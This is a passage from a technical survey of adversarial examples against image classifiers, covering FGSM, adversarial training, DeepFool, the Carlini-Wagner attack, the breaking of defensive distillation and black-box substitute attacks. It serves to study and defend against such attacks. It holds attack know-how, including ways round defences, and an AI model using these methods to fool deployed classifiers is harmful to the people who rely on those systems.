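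Weight decay overestimates the danger from perturbations more when there are more than two classes. It penalises each class's weights as though the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each score, when a single δ affects them all. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST successfully against perturbations of ε = 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve its test error.

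### Training a deep network against the attack

A linear classifier cannot give two training images different scores and also stay constant around each of them. A network with a hidden layer can, provided the layer is large enough, so Goodfellow and colleagues thought it worthwhile to train one for this. Their objective mixes the loss on the clean image with the loss on its FGSM version:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

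They used α = 0.5, their first guess, throughout. The training procedure recomputes the adversarial examples from the current weights as the network changes.

Adversarial training was meant partly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. In a maxout network that already used dropout, it reduced the test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network still made errors on adversarial versions of its own training images, which suggested that it was too small, so the researchers enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and its test error rose to 1.14%. The researchers also trained it adversarially five times, using the error on adversarial validation images to choose the length of training. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result for methods that ignore the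 arrangement of the pixels, though it was not statistically better than an earlier 0.79%.

After retraining, the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When it still misclassified an example, its average confidence was 81.4%. Examples made for the original network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, and examples made for the retrained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. These figures measure resistance to one-step attacks, and networks trained this way later failed against attacks that take several steps.

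To find out whether the gain came from the choice of direction or just from altering the images, the researchers also trained networks on images with random noise. One network was trained with every pixel shifted by +ε or −ε at random, and its error under FGSM was 86.2%. A second was trained with noise drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and ε, and its error was 90.4%. Both are close to the 89.4% error of a network with no such training. This is expected because random noise has an average dot product of zero with any weight vector, so it seldom makes an image harder for the network and sometimes makes it easier.

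The sign function's derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent on the adversarial training objective cannot account for how the attack will change as the weights change. Attacks based on small rotations or on the scaled gradient avoid this problem, but they regularised the network less. Szegedy's group had got its best results by perturbing the hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the pixels usually worked better, because when they perturbed hidden layers, units with no upper limit on their output produced larger outputs until the perturbation no longer mattered.

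### Which models share the weakness, and why examples transfer

If linearity causes the problem, a model that is not linear should avoid it. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre and a low one everywhere else. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. On random noise, where any confident answer is a mistake, an ordinary maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the images. A linear softmax classifier did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

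However, RBF units generalise poorly, and every network whose quadratic units were strong enough to resist the perturbations had a high training error. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb. Designers had chosen nearly linear units because gradients pass through them well, but an attacker can use the same gradients to find perturbations.

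Averaging models hardly helped. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, had an error of 91.1% on examples made for the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples made for just one member. Training a model to represent the images as well as their labels did not help either. One such model had an error of 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under FGSM.

The linear account also explains why an example made for one network fools another. The same perturbation shifts the output of a second linear classifier with weights v by ε·vᵀsign(w). If its weights also have magnitude 0.01 and share their sign with the first classifier's at 60% of the pixels, the shift is 0.96 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.19. This is a fifth of the shift in the original classifier but eleven times what random signs would typically give. Two models that have learned similar weights therefore tend to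 fail in the same direction. When the researchers followed that direction for one MNIST digit, the network's logits were visibly piecewise linear and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, unlike what they would have seen if adversarial examples lay in the pockets that Szegedy's group had imagined.

Models often agree on the wrong label as well. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this is because all these networks resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. They tested other models on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also got an example wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 84.6% of cases. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The gap favours the linear account, but the RBF network was chosen for being nonlinear and still agreed far more often than the 11% expected from picking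 at random among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is itself partly linear. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any classifier that mislabels a 4 tends to call it a 9.

### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the first step of the argument. They pointed out that the shift ε‖w‖₁ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score wᵀx, provided the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes. The ratio of the shift to the score, which determines whether the label flips, therefore stays the same.

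They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both are a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack despite having 51 times as many pixels.

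They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier is not fooled by adversarial examples. Every image had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker who follows its weights has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary and white to go well past it. A person would change their mind at the same point. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

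Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, though, and later mathematical work found settings in which dimension does matter. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures, before training, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs. In a single layer whose d weights have magnitude 1/√d and random signs, the score stays about the same size however large the image is, but the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is ‖w‖₁ = d × 1/√d = √d. At ε = 4/255, the attacker can therefore shift the score by 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image and by 6.09 on an ImageNet one.

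*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a matching result about the attack. For inputs of length √d, the output of such a network is usually close to 1 in size, and one gradient step of length about 1 is enough to change its sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this to a wider range of units. The linear explanation is therefore proven for these networks, but their weights are random, not learned. The enlarged digits behaved differently because the SVM's weights line up with the shape of the digit, so its score grew as fast as the attacker's shift. How much dimension matters in a trained network depends on how much of the image substantially affects its score.

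Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Natural images fill a thin region of the space of all possible images, and along many directions they hardly vary. A boundary that separates the classes within this region can tilt along one of those directions until it lies very close to all the natural images, while changing the labels of almost none of them.

For example, suppose the data have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the classes and one millionth in a second direction. If the weight vector turns from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction, only 0.2% of the labels change, according to their formula. But the distance to the boundary from an image one unit from the centre along the first direction falls from 0.99 to 0.16.

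As a baseline, they use the classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one average to the other, so attacking it means visibly turning one digit into another. They measure the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weight vector and the baseline's. For an SVM separating 3s from 7s, the angle depended on regularisation, which keeps the weights small during training. With the strongest regularisation, the angle was 4 degrees. Among the weakest settings, it reached 83 degrees. There the SVM fitted its training images almost perfectly, but its test error rose, and the perturbations became faint and looked like noise. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels of regularisation.

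The perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs are also faint and noise-like, while those that fool a well-regularised linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting. They did not test this on a deep network, and the transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against it. Szegedy's group had found that two networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share adversarial examples, even though such networks should overfit in different ways.

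Tilting can also occur without overfitting. Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on images rescaled so that every direction had equal variance. When tuned for the best performance, the SVM had a test error of only 1.5%, yet a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

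### When a more linear loss makes a network robust

If networks fail because they are too linear, making them more linear should make them worse. Work from 2018 and 2019 found the reverse.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how close to linear a network is between an image and its FGSM version. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they are exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions, and their algorithm finds every border that a given line crosses. The line to the adversarial example crossed many borders, generally more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The borders would not matter if the gradient were similar on both sides, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of over 250%. Networks trained to be robust had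 up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance.

A comparison in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) indicates how much of a network's weakness one straight step can find. At a limit of 4/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under twenty smaller steps that recompute the gradient each time. After extra training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The linear approximation worked well only for this more robust network.

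The same paper relates this to the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the label, its gradient has length G, and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature ν. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation has length

(G/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

With G = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is tiny, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.25 when ν = 24. Upward curvature brings the boundary closer because the loss rises faster than it would if its slope stayed the same as at the image.

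Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained networks without adversarial examples. They instead penalised changes in the input gradient over a short distance. A wide residual network trained this way had 41.4% accuracy at 8/255 under the twenty-step attack, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the failure of the linear approximation itself. They define γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the perturbation limit, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction:

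γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓL(x)| over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

No allowed perturbation can therefore change the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ₓL(x)| + γ. Their method keeps both terms small. It reached a robust accuracy of 52.81% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 49.79% for their own adversarial training of the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255 it reached 47.0% against 39.7%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images and omit the strongest attack, which would have taken days to run. The method had no advantage at 16/255.

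These claims largely held up under better attacks, though such claims often don't. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, tested published networks from both groups. A targeted gradient attack reduced the accuracy of the network from Qin and colleagues to 52.85%. The better of the two networks from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fell to 38.50%.

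Much of the apparent contradiction comes from using one word for two functions. Goodfellow and colleagues were writing about the network's scores, while the penalties of 2018 and 2019 act on its loss, and a perfectly linear score can produce a sharply curved loss. Take logistic regression again, with an image for which y(wᵀx + b) = 2, and compare a classifier that the attacker can shift by 0.96 with one that the attacker can shift by ten times as much:

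| Shift ε‖w‖₁ | Loss before | Loss after | Straight-line prediction | Gap γ | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | right |
| 9.6 | 0.13 | 7.60 | 1.27 | 6.33 | wrong |

Both classifiers are exactly linear, but the fragile one's loss deviates from a straight line a hundred times more than the other's. When the network labels an image correctly and confidently, the cross-entropy can be linear across the whole allowed set only if it is also nearly flat. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this. When a quadratic approximation to the loss is accurate, the slope term |δᵀ∇ₓL| is at most √(2γ/p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Penalising curvature in the loss therefore also limits its slope.

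This only partly defends the 2014 explanation, because Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces of the network itself, and robust networks had fewer of those too. A linear score is fragile when ε‖w‖₁ is large compared with the lead the perturbation has to overcome, and a network whose scores change slowly is safer whether or not they change linearly, so linearity itself was the wrong thing to blame. The dot-product calculation still gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier and a good first estimate for a deep one, and it explains why a single pattern of signs can fool several models. It does not explain why training produces such steep scores, which is the starting point for later accounts based on the training data.

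## 2015 to 2017: repeated gradient steps and the smallest perturbation that works

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel value as far as the limit allows. If the loss curves, the gradient partway along may point somewhere else. Suppose an image has just two pixel values, ε is 0.1, and a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) raises the loss by

2δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂

The gradient at the original image is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both values by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3, but it stays the same because the last term cancels the first two. The attacker can instead move each value by 0.01 at a time and recompute the gradient after every step. After four steps, the second entry of the gradient turns negative, and the attacker starts lowering the second value. After 18 steps, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1) and the loss has risen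 by 0.4, the most that any perturbation within the limit can achieve.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into a loop of this kind. With pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255, their basic iterative method starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

The Clip function moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. With α set to 1, each step changes a value by one brightness level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough to reach the edge of the allowed set with a few steps to spare. Projected gradient descent, as Mądry's group later used it for training, is the same loop with a random starting point.

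On ImageNet, an attack that can succeed with any wrong label often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as labeling one breed of sled dog as another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that picks the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image and takes steps that lower the loss for that class.

They ran the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Google's Inception v3 network. Under FGSM, accuracy again changed little between ε = 2 and ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where people could not recognise the images either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM for ε below 48, but raising ε further did not make it more effective. The least-likely-class attack made the network mislabel most images even at fairly small ε.

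Repeated steps matter even more when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner picked a random target class for each image and searched for the smallest ε at which each attack produced that class. The search succeeded with FGSM for 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, and with repeated sign steps for 100% and 99%.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped the limit and looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They began with a case that has an exact answer. A linear two-class classifier has a score f(x) = wᵀx + b, and its boundary is the line (or, with more inputs, the hyperplane) where f(x) = 0. The shortest way to the boundary meets it at a right angle:

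δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

If w = (3, 4) and the score is 5, then ‖w‖₂ = 5 and the smallest ℓ2 change is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. It lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which brings it to the boundary. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest change lowers both input values by the score divided by ‖w‖₁, as before, which is 5/(3 + 4) = 5/7, or about 0.71. The largest change to either value in the ℓ2 solution is 0.8.

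For a network, DeepFool uses the gradient of f at the current point in place of w, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from there. When the input is a single number, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if f(x) = x² − 1 and the starting point is x = 3, the nearest boundary is at x = 1. The first three steps lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01, and further steps would get closer to 1 without crossing it. The algorithm therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which after the third step takes x to 0.97, just past the boundary.

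When there are more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each of the others. If y is the network's original label and z_k is the logit of class k, the estimate is

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y‖₂

and the next step goes to the nearest of these approximate boundaries. The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest logit. A class that trails by 2 is at distance 2 if the gap closes at a rate of 1, while a class that trails by 3 is at distance 1 if the gap closes at a rate of 3. The ℓ∞ version divides by the ℓ1 norm instead and changes every pixel value by the same amount. Fewer than three rounds were usually enough to change the label.

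The next table gives the average perturbation each attack needed, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. L-BFGS is the attack Szegedy's group used in 2013.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS | Time per image (DeepFool / FGSM / L-BFGS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 110 ms / 20 ms / over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50 ms / 10 ms / over 2 s |
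| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 1,100 ms / 180 ms / over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 220 ms / 50 ms / over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | 510 ms / 50 ms / – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | 800 ms / 80 ms / – |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and was over 30 times faster. Its lead over FGSM looks larger than it should, partly because FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and the table uses ℓ2. The researchers also gave FGSM a single ε for each dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so easy images got larger perturbations than they needed. On the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's in the ℓ2 norm, but only 1.9 to 3 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm.

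A crude measurement can also mislead someone testing a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's images increased the average distance to the boundary by about 40% and gave a test error of 11.2%, while training on FGSM's images raised the test error to 21.2%. In a similar run at a lower learning rate, they trained on FGSM's images and measured robustness with both attacks. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the improvement and did not show an initial loss of robustness that appeared in the DeepFool measurements. They suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large to be useful for training. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also made the trained network less robust, which supports this explanation.

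DeepFool moves at each step toward the boundary that appears nearest, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. A slower attack soon found much smaller perturbations.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the idea behind the L-BFGS attack, which was to combine the size of the perturbation and the attacker's goal in one objective. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

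minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) over δ, with x + δ a valid image

f(x + δ) = max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ)

The function f is the highest of the other logits minus the target's logit, with a minimum value of −κ. If the logits are 8, 3 and 1 and the target is the second class, f is 5. With κ = 0, f stops decreasing once the target's logit matches the highest of the others, and from then on the attack only has to shrink the perturbation. With κ = 20, f keeps decreasing until the target's logit is 20 higher than any other, which gives an adversarial example that the network mislabels with high confidence.

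They chose this function after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. With random targets, the logit margin succeeded on every image, while the same margin calculated from softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44%. An objective based on probabilities hardly changes while the target is still far behind. A target that trails by 20 logits has a probability of about two in a billion, and cutting the gap to 10 raises this to only 0.00005.

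This flatness makes it impossible to choose a good c. At the original image, the search doesn't move at all unless c is enormous, and one objective based on probabilities needed an average c of about a million. Near the boundary, the probabilities change quickly, and such a large c drives the search towards the target class without keeping the perturbation small. The target's logit, however, changed almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9, so the same c can work throughout the search.

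Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its average perturbation was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner attribute the larger perturbations to the same flatness. Their explanation is right for the untargeted loss, −log p_y, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's logit exceeds the others by about 17, and the gradient becomes zero.

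The explanation works less well for the targeted loss, −log p_t, because its derivative with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is unlikely. The problem with this loss probably arises after the label changes, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

To keep the pixel values valid, the attack replaces them with new variables w that can take any value:

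x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. Clipping the pixels after each step also keeps them in this range, but it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. In practice, the choice between them made little difference. With the logit margin, the average perturbation was 3.47 with the new variables and 3.41 with clipping.

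The remaining choice is c. In the earlier example of the L-BFGS attack, the correct class led the target by 2 − 4r after a perturbation of length r, so the attack needed r to reach 0.5. With the logit margin and κ = 0, the objective becomes

r² + c·max(2 − 4r, 0)

If c is below 0.25, the best r is 2c and the attack fails. For any c of 0.25 or more, the best r is exactly 0.5, whereas cross-entropy overshot when its constant was badly chosen. In real networks, unlike this linear example, a large c can make the perturbation larger, because the first steps favour a successful attack too heavily over a small perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying 20 values and running 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for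 each.

The extra computation produced smaller perturbations. When the attacker could choose the easiest wrong label, the average ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for Carlini and Wagner's own implementation of DeepFool. The figures were 1.36 and 2.11 on MNIST, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks, but it never took more than a few minutes per image.

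The ℓ∞ norm needed a different method, because its gradient affects only the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent shrinks that entry, another becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every entry above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by a tenth whenever all the entries are below it. The gain over repeated sign steps was small. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the average perturbation size was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for repeated sign steps, and with the easiest target, repeated sign steps found slightly smaller perturbations.

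Sparse attacks change as few pixels as possible but may change each of them a lot. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, uses gradients to choose a pair of pixels, changes both by a large amount, and repeats this until the target label appears. Carlini and Wagner instead start by running their ℓ2 attack on the whole image. They then find the pixel that contributed least, reset it to its original value, and repeat the attack on the remaining pixels until it fails. With random targets on CIFAR-10, their attack changed 13 pixels on average and the better version of JSMA changed 58.

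### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known because it broke a defence that had seemed very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing a large network into a small one. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

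A high temperature T spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defender trains a first network at a high T and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture, at the same T, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. The defender sets T back to 1 before using the second network.

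The researchers argued that the recorded probabilities contain more information than a label. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, and a network trained on those values is less likely to become overconfident. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

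They tested the defence with JSMA, allowing it to change at most 112 pixel values and trying all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images.

| Training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation reduced clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points and made the gradients almost disappear. On CIFAR-10, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ in the network distilled at T = 100, compared with 8 in the ordinary network. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

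The tiny gradients were a side effect of changing the temperature. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of their absolute values, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If the correct class's logit would normally be 5 higher than the others, it is now 500 higher. The other classes then have probabilities of around 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero. But multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so it does not move the boundary between classes.

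An attacker can undo the multiplication by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, along with two smaller changes to JSMA. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

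Using the logits instead of the softmax output avoids the vanishing gradient, but the original JSMA still fails. It gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit. If changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects that pixel, even though the unlikely class has no effect on the label. The larger logits of a distilled network make this flaw worse. FGSM remained ineffective even after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

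Their new attacks did not need this fix, because they use the difference between the target class's logit and the largest other logit. All three attacks succeeded on every image. The next table gives the average perturbation for random targets, measured in pixels for the ℓ0 attack.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
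| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by about 80%. Even so, the ℓ∞ distance was only 0.023, which is less than six brightness levels. On MNIST, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between the temperature and the average ℓ2 distance. Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

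They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They used a high κ to make adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network, then tested them on a distilled one. At κ = 40, practically all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough to achieve this.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version. It describes the fault as gradient masking, which researchers later found in many other defences. Carlini and Wagner advised finding out why an attack fails against a new defence, since the cause may be superficial and easy to get around.

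### Comparing minimum-distance attacks

Researchers have continued to develop attacks of this kind. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cites a 2019 attack that adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately, a fast attack from 2021, and σ-zero, a sparse attack from 2025. Papers introducing new attacks usually present evidence that they beat older ones, but *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that these comparisons used different networks, code and amounts of computation. Giving each attack the same number of steps does not make the comparison fair, because one attack may use two passes through the network per step while another restarts several times or searches for its own settings.

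AttackBench gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes for each image. It keeps the best adversarial example each attack finds, whereas many implementations return the last one. It then treats the smallest distance found by any attack for each image as the result of an ideal attack.

The score for an attack comes from its curve of robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area A beneath it. If ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ the smallest limit at which the ideal attack succeeds on every image, and A* the area for the ideal attack, the score is

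(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Suppose a network labels two images correctly and the smallest known distances are 0.2 and 0.4. Then ε₀ = 0.4 and A* is the average distance, 0.3. An attack that finds distances of 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35 and a score of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The final ranking averages the scores over several networks.

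Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and very few attacks outperformed the rest. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. An attack's published results may therefore not apply to its version in a given software library.

Nobody knows the true minimum distances, so a perfect score means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also combines several minimum-distance attacks. It lets a search target a chosen class but accepts any wrong label found along the way. Each distance found this way is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

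## From 2016: models the attacker cannot see, and photographed objects

Most of the attacks described so far need the network's weights, and all of them deliver the altered input as a file, with every value exactly as computed. An attacker targeting a commercial image service does not have its weights, and an attack on a car must also work when the pattern is seen through a camera. In 2016, several groups began to measure how well attacks work under these conditions.

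### Training a substitute on the target's own labels

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so attackers can train their own network, attack it, and submit the results to the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Training a network normally takes a large set of labelled images, but in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target's outputs as labels.

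Their attacker starts with a small set of images, asks the target to label them and trains a substitute on the answers. Random noise did not work as extra training data, so the attacker makes new images from the old ones:

x′ = x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_k(x))

Here k is the label the target gave x, F_k is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The step moves the image in a direction where the substitute's output changes quickly, because extra labels are most useful there. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the set doubles with every round.

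The first target was a network that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained on MNIST digits uploaded by the researchers. The network returned only labels. Starting from 150 test digits, the researchers trained a substitute that was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the FGSM images made using the substitute at ε = 0.3. They trained another substitute starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, which they expanded to 6,400. This substitute was 67.00% accurate, and MetaMind's network mislabelled 78.72% of the images made using it. When the researchers used logistic regression as the substitute, a model trained by Amazon mislabelled 96.19% of the images and one trained by Google mislabelled 88.94%.

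MetaMind's network was not a strong target, since its accuracy was 94.97% and it made about three times as many errors on clean digits as the small networks of 2013. The perturbations were also large. On a network the researchers had trained themselves, 22.35% of adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

The method still matters for judging defences, because a defence that makes the target's gradients useless leaves the substitute's gradients intact. Papernot and colleagues report that their attack evaded defences that made adversarial examples harder to compute. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the method to other kinds of target. Neural networks and logistic regression both worked as substitutes for every kind of model in the study except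 decision trees.

### Attacking several networks at once

Adversarial examples made for one network are much less likely to make another network give a particular wrong label than to make it give any wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using five ImageNet networks and 100 images. When they made targeted examples for one network, another network gave the target label at most 4% of the time.

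They reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. Their attack therefore averages the probabilities from k networks and maximises the average for the target class t:

minimise −log(α₁p_t⁽¹⁾ + … + α_k p_t⁽ᵏ⁾) over δ

The weights α add up to 1, and the researchers made them equal. The objective does not require the image to fool every network. If two of four networks give the target a probability near 1 and the other two near 0, the average is about 0.5 and the loss is only about 0.69.

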